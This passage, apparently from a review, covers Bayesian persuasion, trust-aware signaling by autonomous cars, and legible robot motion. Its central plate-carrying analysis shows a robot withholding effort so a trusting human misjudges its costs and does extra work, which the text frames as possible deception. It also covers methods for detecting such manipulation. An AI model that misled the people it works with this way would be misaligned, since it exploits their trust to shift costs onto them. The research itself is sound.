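Σₐ P(a) × P(θ | a) = Σₐ P(a | θ) × P(θ) = P(θ) × Σₐ P(a | θ) = P(θ)

The first step is Bayes' rule with both sides multiplied by P(a). The last step holds because a robot with a given θ must take some action, so the probabilities of its actions add up to one. The posterior, averaged over the actions the robot might take, therefore equals the prior.

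The pedestrian who gave "cautious" a 10% chance should expect the car to brake 26% of the time, given braking rates of 80% for cautious cars and 20% for others. The pedestrian's belief that the car is cautious rises to 31% if it brakes and falls to just under 3% if it doesn't. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, these average 10%, the same as the starting belief. That average covers all the cars the pedestrian might meet. If this car is cautious, the pedestrian's belief after one crossing averages 25%, so the evidence still tends to move it toward the truth.

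The result limits what a robot can achieve by choosing its actions with the observer's beliefs in mind. But when the observer's choice depends on whether their belief passes a threshold, as in the block tower example, the robot can still gain by moving that belief past the threshold more often, even if the average belief stays fixed.

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow worked out how much can be gained in this way. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the correct verdict, so he convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half. (At exactly one half he is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume he convicts.) Both initially believe the probability of guilt is 0.3. The judge always acquits if he sees no evidence, and convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty if he sees the result of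 a perfect test.

The prosecutor does best with a test that errs only against innocent defendants. It returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of innocent ones, so the total share of "guilty" results is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of these results are correct, so the judge's belief in guilt after seeing one is exactly 0.5, and the judge convicts 60% of the time. Convicting is still a best response to a "guilty" result, even though the judge knows how the test works and that the prosecutor chose it to maximize convictions.

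No test can do better because of the average-belief result. Each conviction requires a belief in guilt of at least 0.5, and the average belief has to stay at 0.3, so the conviction rate can't exceed 0.3/0.5, or 60%. With a prior of 0.1, the limit is 0.1/0.5, or 20%, and the best test reports "guilty" for only one innocent defendant in nine. Neither test makes the judge's verdicts more accurate. With a prior of 0.3, for example, the judge is correct 70% of the time whether she acquits everyone or follows the prosecutor's test.

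This result depends on commitment, which means the prosecutor has to choose the test before learning the result, tell the judge how it works and report the result honestly. If the prosecutor could secretly switch to a test that always reports "guilty", the judge would still trust the original test and convict everyone. The judge's average belief in guilt would then be 0.5 instead of 0.3, because the judge would be using the wrong likelihood. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader who can't commit never gains more than one who can, if the other person understands how the persuader behaves. The 60% conviction rate is therefore also an upper limit for less binding communication.

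A persuader also needs to know the other person's prior. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) considers an experienced judge who knows how often defendants are guilty and an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't. In the original example, if the prosecutor designs the test for a prior of 0.3 but the true figure is 0.2, a report of "guilty" raises the judge's belief only to 0.37, so the judge never convicts. If the prosecutor designs it for 0.2 and the true figure is 0.3, the judge convicts 47.5% of the time instead of 60%. Overestimating the prior hurts the prosecutor far more than underestimating it, so an uncertain prosecutor has reason to choose a more accurate test.

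### A car that signals its intent

Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025), in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, apply this to driving. A self-driving car and a human driver reach an intersection at about the same time. The car intends either to go or to stop, and the driver doesn't know which. This intent is the car's type, although it is a plan rather than an objective. The car can signal by nudging forward a little before the driver decides whether to drive recklessly or to drive only if the way is clear. The driver's payoffs are as follows:

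| | Car goes | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Driver is reckless | −r | 1 |
| Driver goes only if clear | 0 | −1 |

The penalty for a collision is r, which is greater than 1. The car's reward is 1 if the driver is careful and −1 if not, whatever the car intends.

If p is the driver's probability that the car will go, recklessness is worth (1 − p) − rp on average and care is worth −(1 − p). These are equal when p = 2/(2 + r), and the driver is careful when p is at or above this threshold. With r = 2, the threshold is one half, as it was for the judge.

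Peng and colleagues doubt that drivers take a car's signals at face value, so they mix the driver's prior with the posterior from Bayes' rule:

belief = (1 − τ) × prior + τ × Bayesian posterior

The trust weight τ (tau) runs from 0, for a driver who ignores the signal, to 1, for one who updates fully on it. It is separate from the notion of a trusting observer, which is about what the human assumes about the robot's motives.

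The most convincing signal possible would raise the Bayesian posterior to 1. Even then, a driver with prior λ (lambda) reaches a belief of only (1 − τ)λ + τ. For this to be at or above the threshold, trust must satisfy

τ ≥ (threshold − λ) / (1 − λ)

If r = 2 and the driver gives a 0.2 chance that the car will go, the minimum trust is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. If the driver gives a 0.4 chance, the minimum is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. When a driver's trust is below the minimum, no signal can make the driver careful. The more strongly people expect self-driving cars to give way, the more trust a car needs before it can warn them that it won't. A higher collision cost lowers the minimum.

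The formula makes the strong assumption that a driver's doubts exert a fixed pull back toward the prior, however clear the evidence. A driver who followed Bayes' rule would instead include those doubts in the likelihood, by allowing that a car that intends to stop might also nudge forward. That driver could become nearly certain after a clear enough movement. The theorem does not establish which description fits real drivers; that has to be tested empirically.

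In the simulation, eight self-driving cars and eight human-driven ones followed a figure-eight track with an intersection in the middle. Peng and colleagues set the prior to 0.2, r to 3 and τ to 0.6, which puts the threshold at 0.4. They ran three versions for an hour each:

- Cars that never signaled always gave way. There were no collisions, but the drivers were never careful, and the self-driving cars sometimes got stuck.
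- Cars that assumed full trust nudged forward by 1.45 units. This raised the drivers' belief to only 0.32, so the drivers went ahead recklessly. The cars proceeded as if the signal had worked, and 20.3% of the encounters ended in a collision.
- Cars that used the correct trust weight nudged forward by 1.64 units. There were no collisions, and the drivers were careful in 38.0% of encounters.

A car that always revealed its intent would have made drivers careful only 20% of the time. Drivers are careful more often than that because cars that intend to stop still nudge forward about 22% of the time under these settings. Peng and colleagues call the method transparent because the car commits to this policy publicly. It is transparent only if drivers know the policy, or if their intuitions about nudging happen to match it, as the model assumes.

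The simulated human drivers were programs that followed the trust formula, with exactly the prior and trust weight that the most successful cars assumed. The results therefore confirm the arithmetic and show how much worse a car could do with a wrong assumption about trust, but they give no evidence about how people respond to a nudge. Peng and colleagues say tests with people are still needed and later models should let trust change from one encounter to the next.

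### What people expect before a robot acts

Researchers usually choose a prior for the human. Lee and colleagues assume a uniform one. Losey and Sadigh assume that the human knows the distribution from which the robot's θ is drawn, and they compare uniform and concentrated distributions. Few experiments have measured people's priors about a robot's objective. The closest evidence concerns people's attitudes, impressions and predictions about AI opponents in games.

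Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, come closest to measuring a prior. They had 600 people in Japan play a single round of a game for money and compared them with 604 people in an earlier American study. Each person faced either another human or an AI and predicted what the other player would do. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, 45% of the Japanese participants and 51% of the Americans predicted that the AI would cooperate. In a second game, where the other player moved first and had to risk a safe payoff to cooperate, the figures were 70% and 83%.

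The Japanese predictions were close to the truth. The researchers had made the AI cooperate as often as Japanese participants did with each other, which was 41% of the time in the first game and 68% in the second. But the instructions had told participants that the AI's developers were making it sensitive to outcomes much as people are, so the experiment partly created the expectations it measured. The share of people who predict cooperation is also different from the average probability they give it. If everyone thought cooperation was 60% likely, 100% of them would predict it.

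The same experiments suggest that people's behavior may not reliably show what they expect. Among Americans who moved second and expected cooperation, 80% cooperated with a human but only 35% with an AI, even though they had similar expectations of both. *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) describes a program that infers from a person's movements which of four models of a robot that person has in mind. Such a program could measure priors without a questionnaire, but it would have to separate what people expect of a robot from how much they care about its payoff.

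Other studies give indirect evidence. In a survey of pedestrians for *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), 45% thought it was safe to cross in front of an automated vehicle, 17% disagreed and the rest were neutral. These answers may not reflect prior beliefs about the car's objective, because the researchers asked after an experiment with such vehicles and a person might feel unsafe because they doubt the car's sensors rather than its priorities. In *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, Laakasuo (2023) asked 624 people to rate how moral a human or one of four robots seemed from a picture, before they read about any decision it had made. They rated the human highest and the robot they found creepiest lowest. If such impressions affect what people expect a robot to do, people could hold different priors about two robots with the same reward function because the robots look different.

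Questions about morality can also conflate what people expect with what they approve of. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* reviews experiments in which participants found it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save four, and another that found no such difference. Someone might think a robot should make this choice but not expect it to.

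*Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions* describes a driving-simulator experiment in which people were told that automated vehicles drove defensively to avoid collisions. Brain measurements, and to some extent people's driving, indicated that they weighed their options differently when facing an automated vehicle than when facing a human driver. The experiment suggests that a sentence or two of description can affect how people approach a vehicle they have never seen move, but it doesn't show what they would have expected without the description.

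### When the prior is wrong

Suppose a pedestrian thinks half of all self-driving cars are cautious, when the true figure is 10%. After seeing a car brake once, the pedestrian is 80% sure that it's cautious, but only 31% of the cars that brake are cautious. The pedestrian correctly judges how likely each kind of car is to brake and makes no error in the calculation, so the overconfidence comes entirely from the prior.

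The average-belief result no longer holds for this pedestrian. Averaged over many cars, belief in "cautious" falls from 50% to about 36% after one crossing, closer to the true 10%. If people's opinions of a type of robot tend to move in one direction as they see more of it, their prior or their likelihood was probably wrong.

An error lasts longer when the prior was more extreme. If a car really is cautious and brakes at every crossing, an observer who began at 1% must see it brake four times to think "cautious" more likely than not, and one who began at one in a million must see it brake ten times. If the observer never considered the true objective, or if two objectives look the same in the observer's situation, no amount of braking will correct the error. Telling people about the objective may then work better than another demonstration.

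People can act on a wrong prior and still get a good result. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a game in which three players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If all the players reason perfectly, they all choose zero. The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against two early chatbots, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Students who chose zero against the chatbots said they expected the chatbots to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate. Barak and Costa-Gomes argue that people have no established prior about how language models play. The expectation of perfect reasoning was far off here, since both chatbots chose 50. But a student who chose zero still won, because two-thirds of the average of 0, 50 and 50 is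 about 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50.

A similar mistake at the intersection could lead to a large loss. With r = 2, a driver who thinks the car has a 20% chance of going expects to gain 0.4 by driving recklessly. If the car in fact goes 60% of the time, the driver loses 0.8 on average, twice as much as a careful driver would.

A wrong prior also removes the limit on persuasion. If 10% of defendants are guilty and the judge knows this, the prosecutor can secure convictions at most 20% of the time. If the judge believes the figure is 30%, the prosecutor can use a test designed for that prior to secure convictions 49% of the time, without lying about the test or its results. About four in five of the people convicted are then innocent. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies persuasion between people who start from different beliefs. A robot's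 designers could be in the prosecutor's position whenever they know more than the public about how often their robots pursue a particular objective.

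## Trusting and strategic observers: the plate-carrying game

The judge in the persuasion example knew that the prosecutor had picked the test to win convictions. A person watching a robot may never consider that its actions could also be chosen to influence them. If a robot brings one plate from the kitchen, its objective may discourage carrying two, or its software may have predicted that bringing one will get the person to carry the rest. Losey and Sadigh use a small game to work out when a robot benefits from holding back like this. The answer depends on how the human interprets the single plate, and it depends heavily on an assumption about whose job it is to carry the plates.

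### Four models of the human

In this game, the robot knows both its own effort cost θ and the human's effort cost. The human knows only their own cost and the distribution θ is drawn from. To choose its actions, the robot needs a model of how the human will respond, and Losey and Sadigh compare four such models.

A conservative robot acts as if the human already knew θ. The two then play the Nash equilibrium, and the robot never exploits the human's uncertainty because it doesn't model that uncertainty.

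An optimistic robot acts as if it could teach the human any value of θ. It picks the value that would be most useful for the human to believe and plans for a human who believes it. The model leaves out how the human would come to believe this, so the outcome it describes is an upper limit on how well the robot could do.

In the other two models, the human is a strategic or trusting observer who learns about θ from the robot's actions. The strategic human expects the strategy the robot actually uses, while the trusting human expects the conservative robot's strategy. They can therefore draw different conclusions from the same plate.

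All four are models in the robot's software, and any of them can be wrong about the actual person. For example, a robot may plan for a trusting human when the person is strategic.

### Planning for a trusting human

Strategic humans are hard to plan for because the robot's best action and the human's interpretation of it depend on each other. A trusting human's interpretation depends only on the conservative strategy, so it stays the same no matter how the robot changes its plans.

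Losey and Sadigh show that this turns the two-player game into a Markov decision process, a standard planning problem with a single decision-maker. What happens next in such a problem depends only on the current state and the action taken. Here the state has three parts: the physical situation, the human's effort cost, and the human's current belief about θ. From any state, the robot's software can predict the effect of an action in three steps:

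1. It works out what a conservative robot would do for every possible θ.
2. It averages over the human's belief to find the human's next action.
3. It calculates the new physical situation and, from the human's learning rule, the new belief.

The human's belief becomes one more thing the robot can change by acting, like the number of plates on the table. Losey and Sadigh compare the human to a machine part that has no motor of its own and moves only when other parts move. The robot can't make the human pick up plates, but its actions can give them a belief that leads them to do so.

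The robot can mislead without being programmed to, because the software searches for the plan with the highest total reward, and that plan includes a misleading action whenever the resulting belief is valuable enough. The method also allows for a human who doesn't use Bayes' rule. In the paper's simulation of a human and a robot pushing a table, for example, the human adjusts a single estimate of θ a little at a time.

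The first step is difficult because it requires solving the known-θ game for every θ. Losey and Sadigh acknowledge that this quickly becomes infeasible in tasks with many situations and actions. They suggest avoiding the equilibrium calculations by planning for a human who is both trusting and short-sighted.

### One plate or two

The game has two rounds. In each, the human and the robot choose at the same time to bring zero, one or two plates. The robot's reward is plates minus effort, as before, and the human's has the same form. Both rewards count every plate on the table at the end, whoever brought it, but each subtracts only that player's own effort. The robot's effort parameter is θ = 0.2 and the human's is 0.25. A prohibitive penalty applies if both carry plates in the same round, so one has to wait.

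Suppose it is clear to both that the robot is carrying. A round is then worth 1 − θ to the robot if it brings one plate and 2 − 4θ if it brings two. Two plates are better when

2 − 4θ > 1 − θ, or θ < 1/3

and one plate is better than none when θ < 1. The robot should therefore bring two plates if θ is below 1/3, one if it is between 1/3 and 1, and none if it is above 1. A trusting human uses these cut-offs to interpret what the robot does.

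The human's cost is also below 1/3, so a human who carries should bring two plates. In all of Losey and Sadigh's examples, the human waits in the first round unless the robot is optimistic. The human then takes over if their average estimate of θ is above 1/3, which means they think the robot is too reluctant to bring two. The table shows what follows each first trip when the robot's θ is 0.2 and the human is trusting.

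| Robot's first trip | What the human concludes | Second round | Robot's total | Human's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two plates | θ is below 1/3 | Robot brings two | 2.4 | 4 |
| One plate | θ is between 1/3 and 1 | Human brings two | 2.8 | 2 |
| No plates | θ is above 1 | Human brings two | 2 | 1 |

The robot does best by bringing one plate, although it would bring two if the human knew its objective. By bringing one rather than two, it gains 0.4, the human loses 2, and the table ends up with three plates instead of four. Whether this counts as deception depends on the definition.

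The optimistic robot would plan to bring nothing in either round, expecting the human to bring two plates each time, for a total of 4. But the trusting human has to learn from what the robot does, and waits in the first round. If the optimistic robot met this human, it would get only 2.

Other robots would hold back too. A robot that brings one plate, and so gets the human to bring two, receives 3 − θ, which is three plates minus the effort of its own trip. If it brings two plates in both rounds, it receives 4 − 8θ. It should hold back when

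3 − θ > 4 − 8θ, or θ > 1/7

Every robot with θ between 1/7 and 1/3 therefore does better by acting like a robot with θ above 1/3. The upper cut-off stays at 1 because a robot that brings nothing still gets the human to carry two plates and receives 2, and 3 − θ is more than 2 only if θ is below 1.

The trusting human doesn't realize that the lower cut-off has moved from 1/3 to 1/7. A strategic human does.

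### How the prior changes the outcome

Losey and Sadigh first give the human a uniform prior on θ from 0 to 1.5. After seeing one plate, the trusting human thinks θ is between 1/3 and 1, with an average of 2/3. The strategic human thinks it is between 1/7 and 1, with an average of 4/7. Both averages are above 1/3, so both humans take over and earn 2.

Understanding the robot's incentives doesn't help the strategic human here because, under this prior, most robots that bring one plate are reluctant. Only 22% of them (those with θ between 1/7 and 1/3) are holding back. The strategic human's estimate is accurate for the group as a whole, and the robot with θ = 0.2 benefits from being indistinguishable from the others. Similarly, the judge in the persuasion example convicts innocent defendants because their test results look just like those of the guilty.

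The second prior is concentrated near zero. It is an exponential distribution with a scale of 0.1, so the probability density is proportional to e^(−θ/0.1). The average θ is 0.1, and 96% of robots have a θ below 1/3. If someone with this prior learns that θ is above a cut-off, their average estimate becomes the cut-off plus 0.1, apart from a tiny correction for the upper limit of 1. The trusting human's estimate is therefore 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43, and the strategic human's is 1/7 + 0.1, or about 0.24.

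Now only the trusting human takes over, and earns 2. The strategic human would wait, so the robot has no reason to hold back. It brings two plates in both rounds, and the human earns 4. Losey and Sadigh give the strategic estimate as 0.22, but the 1/7 cut-off implies 0.24. Both figures are below 1/3, so the discrepancy doesn't change who carries the plates.

The next table extends the comparison to other priors. The last column gives the share of single-plate robots that are holding back, assuming that robots expect one plate to work.

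| Prior on θ | Trusting human's estimate after one plate | Strategic human's estimate after one plate | Share holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 22% |
| Exponential, scale 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 85% |
| Exponential, scale 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 62% |
| Exponential, scale 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 50% |
| Concentrated near 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | under 1% |

At a scale of 0.2, the strategic human's estimate is 0.331, just short of 1/3. It passes 1/3 at a scale of about 0.203, and above that scale the strategic human takes over as well.

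The last prior mirrors the exponential with a scale of 0.1, so high values of θ are common and low ones are rare. Under this prior, the robot can mislead both the trusting and the strategic human. The strategic human knows that a robot with θ = 0.2 would hold back, but considers such robots so rare that a single plate almost certainly signals real reluctance. Thinking strategically helps only if the person also finds it plausible that the robot could easily carry more.

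No exponential prior protects the trusting human, however concentrated it is near zero. With a scale of 0.01, the prior probability that θ is above 1/3 is about three in a quadrillion, yet the trusting human treats a single plate as proof of it, because the trusting human in the game is also an exact observer, who never attributes an action to a mistake. If the human instead thinks a robot will bring the wrong number of plates 5% of the time, then with an exponential prior of scale 0.1, the average estimate after one plate is about 0.23, and the human waits. Assuming that robots make mistakes could therefore protect a person who has never thought about robots influencing people.

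### Who carries when either could

A plate is worth 1 to the human no matter who brings it or how many others are on the table. Without the penalty for both carrying at the same time, the human's best action would be to bring two plates in every round, whatever they believed about θ, and the robot would gain nothing by changing that belief. Losey and Sadigh describe the penalty as a simplification, but only the penalty makes the human's best action depend on what they think the robot will do.

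The penalty also creates more than one equilibrium. In the final round, the robot can bring two plates while the human waits, or the human can bring two while the robot waits. In either case, neither could do better by changing only their own action. Losey and Sadigh assume that the robot carries when both costs are below 1/3.

After seeing one plate, a strategic human with the uniform prior would rather wait than carry if they could count on the robot to carry in the second round. They would then have a 2/9 chance of two more plates and a 7/9 chance of one, for an average of 1.22, while carrying two plates themselves is worth 2 − 4 × 0.25 = 1. The trusting human expects a reluctant robot to bring one plate, so waiting and carrying are worth the same to them.

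So these humans take over because both sides expect them to, not because carrying is better for them than letting the robot carry. Once the robot is going to wait, the human gets 1 by carrying and nothing by waiting too.

The result changes if both sides always expect the robot to carry. If the robot with θ = 0.2 brings one plate in the first round, it still has to bring two in the second, for a total of 2 instead of 2.4. It therefore brings two plates in both rounds, and even a trusting human with the uniform prior earns 4.

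The first round also depends on expectations. Under the uniform prior, the human's average estimate of θ is 0.75 before the robot acts, which is above 1/3. If the human followed the second-round rule from the start, they would carry two plates in each round, and the robot would get 4 for doing nothing.

Losey and Sadigh acknowledge that people and robots won't always settle on the same equilibrium, and that a complete solution would need to account for this uncertainty. They prove that a human who trusts the robot in their game can lose half their reward, but only under a particular rule about who carries the plates, which someone who bought a robot to set the table might never accept.

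### Whether people allow for influence

A robot usually can't tell in advance whether a person is trusting or strategic. With the exponential prior and a scale of 0.1, the robot with θ = 0.2 gets 2.8 if it holds back and the human takes over, 2 if it holds back and the human waits, and 2.4 if it brings two plates each time. So holding back is worthwhile only if the human takes over more than half the time.

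Some evidence suggests that it often would. According to *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, people are generally poor at detecting deception, and one theory holds that they assume by default that others tell the truth. That research is mainly about what people say, though, so it may not apply to a robot that carries plates without speaking.

Teo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Leave a trace*, studied actions instead. Participants played either suspects who had stolen someone's snacks or detectives who inferred what a suspect had done from the traces left behind. The suspects changed their behavior strategically when trying to deceive. The detectives became less certain when a suspect might be deceptive, which could be a sensible response, but the researchers note other explanations. They conclude that people are good at planning deceptive actions but struggle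 to reason about other people's. On this evidence, someone could be strategic when choosing their own actions but close to trusting when interpreting a robot's.

Other experiments show people thinking further ahead. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 67 people played 150 rounds as an employee deciding whether to work or shirk, against an employer deciding whether to inspect. The employer was a computer program, but the players believed it was another person. The model that best fit their choices was one in which players consider how their own actions will influence the employer's next move. But these players had 150 rounds to learn, and the game was openly competitive. Someone setting the table with a new robot has seen one trip and has no obvious reason to see the robot as an opponent.

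### Deeper levels of suspicion

If the human can anticipate that the robot will hold back, the robot's software can predict that expectation. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates what happens as each side in turn reasons one level deeper than the other.

In their game, a buyer chooses between an apple and an orange at opposite ends of a corridor and walks to the one they choose. A seller watches and sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer then purchases one. At the lowest level, the buyer simply weighs how much they like each fruit against the walk. If a seller who assumes this sees the buyer walk eight steps for an apple, the seller infers that the apple is worth about eight to the buyer and sets its price just below that.

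A buyer who expects this kind of seller will hide their preferences. When the apple is very close, the buyer takes it even if they prefer oranges, because this makes the seller lower the price of the orange. A seller who expects this trick ignores the choice of a nearby fruit and charges the same price for both. But if the buyer walks to the more distant fruit, the seller treats that as stronger evidence of a preference than before, because a buyer who wanted to hide a preference would have taken the closer one.

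Adding another level of reasoning helps the buyer very little. The skeptical seller can hardly be tricked, so the most sophisticated buyer behaves much like the one who was trying to fool a naive seller. Alon and colleagues suggest that the benefits of deeper reasoning level off, at least in games like this one. They also cite an estimate that people reason 1.6 levels deep on average, but they didn't test their game with people.

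A similar thing happens with the plates. Take the exponential prior with a scale of 0.1:

- The trusting human takes over after one plate.
- A robot that expects a trusting human brings one plate if θ is between 1/7 and 1.
- A human who expects this robot doubts the single plate and waits, but still takes over if the robot brings nothing, since only a very reluctant robot would do that.
- A robot that expects the doubting human has no use for a single plate. It brings two plates in both rounds if θ is below 1/4, because 4 − 8θ is then more than 2. Otherwise, it brings nothing and lets the human take over.

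The process can stop here. If the human now sees the robot bring nothing, they infer that θ is above 1/4. Their average estimate is 0.35, so they still take over. As long as they remain doubtful of a robot that brings one plate, neither side gains by changing its behavior. The robot with θ = 0.2 brings two plates each time, as Losey and Sadigh say it should against a strategic human.

However, suspicion leaves both players worse off when the robot really is reluctant. With a trusting human, a robot with θ = 0.5 brings one plate and the human then brings two, so the robot earns 2.5 and the human earns 2. A suspicious human would doubt that signal, so the robot brings nothing in the first round, which is the only way to convince them that it is reluctant. The robot then earns 2 and the human earns 1.

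Whether suspicion helps the human overall depends on which robots are common. Under the exponential prior, a suspicious human gains 2 with about 16% of robots and loses 1 with about 8%. If θ is instead uniform from 0 to 1.5 and the human treats single plates with the same suspicion, they gain 2 with only about 7% of robots and lose 1 with 50%.

### When suspicion is misplaced

In the plate game, the suspicious human at least understands how the robot reasons. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, simulated what happens when the other player is simpler than the observer thinks. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of some money, and neither gets anything if the receiver rejects the offer. Simple senders start low and raise their offers after rejections. Random senders make arbitrary offers,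 so a receiver facing one should accept almost anything.

A more sophisticated sender exploits this by opening with a fairly generous offer, which a simple sender would almost never make, and then dropping to very low ones. An unsuspecting receiver concludes that the sender is choosing offers at random and accepts the low offers. A suspicious receiver recognizes the trick and rejects low offers to appear more demanding, which gets a better deal from some senders.

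The suspicious receiver does worse against other senders. It takes an average of five rounds to recognize a truly random sender, compared with two for the unsuspecting receiver. When it meets a simple sender, the low offers don't match what it expects from a cunning sender, so it decides they are random and accepts them. The simple sender would have raised its offers after a rejection, but the receiver never rejects one, so it never learns this. Alon and colleagues propose this as a possible mechanism for paranoia, in which a person reads too much strategy into simple behavior and then avoids the evidence that would correct the mistake. Their results come entirely from simulated players that always assume the other side reasons exactly one level below them, whereas a person might consider several levels at once. That assumption makes this kind of error more likely.

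An observer may be able to resist manipulation without working out how it is done. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) point out that shallow reasoners can't correctly model deeper ones but can notice when behavior doesn't fit any type they know. For each known type of sender, their receiver checks whether the offers look typical and whether its own earnings are about what it should expect. If no type passes both checks, it stops cooperating for good. This goes beyond adding "none of these" to the list of possible objectives, because the receiver also has a plan for what to do next.

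In the 2024 preprint's simulations, the cunning sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected when there were no checks. With the checks, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The sender knew how the checks worked and still pretended to be random, but had to make more varied and more generous offers to pass. No single setting of the checks was best against every sender, and checks that were too strict made the receiver reject senders that really were random and lose money.

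These checks wouldn't help the trusting human in the plate game. The robot carries one plate and then none, as the human expects of a reluctant robot that leaves the rest to them. The human also earns 2 in total, as they expected after the first plate.

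## Actions chosen to make the objective clear

In the plate game, a robot that really is reluctant to carry two plates can convince a suspicious human only by bringing none, which leaves them both worse off. Robots often have less wasteful ways to reduce a person's uncertainty. A robot arm reaching for one of two cups can swing its hand out to the side, away from the other cup, so that people watching realize sooner which cup it will pick up. The arm has to inform people while doing its job, in whatever situation it is in, unlike a teacher who selects the most instructive examples in advance.

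### Predictable and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion, which matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, from legible motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal identify it quickly and confidently. Handwriting can also be predictable without being legible, as when a diary is in the scrawl that the writer's friends would expect.

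Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, set out the formulas in full. Both properties depend on a cost function C, which measures how inefficient a trajectory ξ seems to the observer. The cost might simply be the length of the path. Predictability falls exponentially as the cost rises:

predictability(ξ) = e^(−C(ξ))

The most predictable reach is therefore the cheapest one, straight to the cup.

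For legibility, the observer has seen the hand move only from its start S to its current position Q, and uses Bayes' rule to judge each possible goal G:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × e^(−[C(path so far) + V_G(Q)]) / e^(−V_G(S))

V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of reaching G from Q. The fraction compares the cost of reaching G by way of the path so far with the cost of the best path from the start. This is the noisy likelihood again, with wasted movement as the reward lost. The legibility score averages the probability that the observer gives to the true goal G* over the whole motion:

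legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) shrinks over time, so early clarity counts most. A simple choice is the time remaining.

Suppose two cups stand 10 cm apart, 40 cm in front of the hand, and each centimeter of path adds a penalty of 1. The hand is going for the right-hand cup, and it can go straight there or bend its path to pass 7.5 cm further to the right at the halfway point. The table shows how strongly an observer who started with even odds would believe that the hand is going for the right-hand cup.

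| Forward distance covered | Straight reach | Bent reach |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60% | 84% |
| 50% | 77% | 99% |
| 75% | 96% | over 99% |

The bend lengthens the path by 7% and raises the legibility score from 0.67 to 0.82. It also makes the motion much less predictable, since someone who knew the goal would expect the hand to go straight there.

Dragan and Srinivasa's software starts with the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the legibility score. These adjustments produce exaggerated motion, although the robot was never programmed to exaggerate. The closer together the objects are, the more the path has to bend. With three objects in a row, however, the most legible reach for the middle one is straight, because bending either way would suggest one of its neighbors.

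### How well people identified the goal

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the two properties with 432 people online. Each video showed a moving dot, a two-armed robot (HERB) or a person heading for one of two objects placed close together. To measure legibility, they asked participants to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. A wrong answer scored zero, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came. The exaggerated motion averaged 6.75 and the direct motion 5.73, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The difference between the two motions was significant (p = 0.019) but small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in scores.

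To measure predictability, the researchers told other participants the goal and asked them to draw the path they expected, then rate how well the video matched it. On average, people rated the direct path 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale, but this did not hold for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object, each described something different. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected HERB to move one joint at a time. The researchers had assumed that a single cost function described everyone's expectations, but there may be no such function for an unfamiliar robot.

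The legibility formula also has a flaw even when the cost function is right. The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out when the observer compares goals. The observer therefore considers only which goal the hand has made more progress toward, however strange the path has been. As a result, in one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, software that maximizes the legibility score keeps bending the path outward without limit.

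They dealt with this by limiting how inefficient the path could be, and tested seven limits on 297 people using the moving dot. Legibility rose until the limit reached 40 and then leveled off. With the highest limit, 320, people tended either to identify the goal almost immediately or to wait until the end. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of the motion and then said where they thought the dot was going. They were more confident and more often right with a limit of 40 than with the direct path or a limit of 320. At 320, they were also more likely to believe that the dot was heading for neither object. Real observers evidently consider something like the "none of these" hypothesis, and too much exaggeration makes it more plausible.

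Those participants only watched videos. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports a test in which people worked alongside a physical robot. The results suggest that predictable and legible motion improved task performance, made the collaboration more fluent and increased people's trust or comfort. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) summarizes this line of work as showing that people preferred legible motion to merely predictable motion.

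### Demonstrating an objective during a joint task

When two agents work together, a mistaken belief affects what the uncertain one does next, and this may help or hinder the other. Li, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024), in *Intent Demonstration in General-Sum Dynamic Games via Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations*, model this as a game that unfolds over time. One agent knows θ, and the others each have an estimate of it. The informed agent plans over both the physical state and these estimates, and tries to minimize

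ρ₁ × task cost + ρ₂ × (estimate − θ)²

added up over time and over all the uncertain agents. The weights ρ₁ and ρ₂ (rho) determine how much the informed agent cares about the task and about correcting the others.

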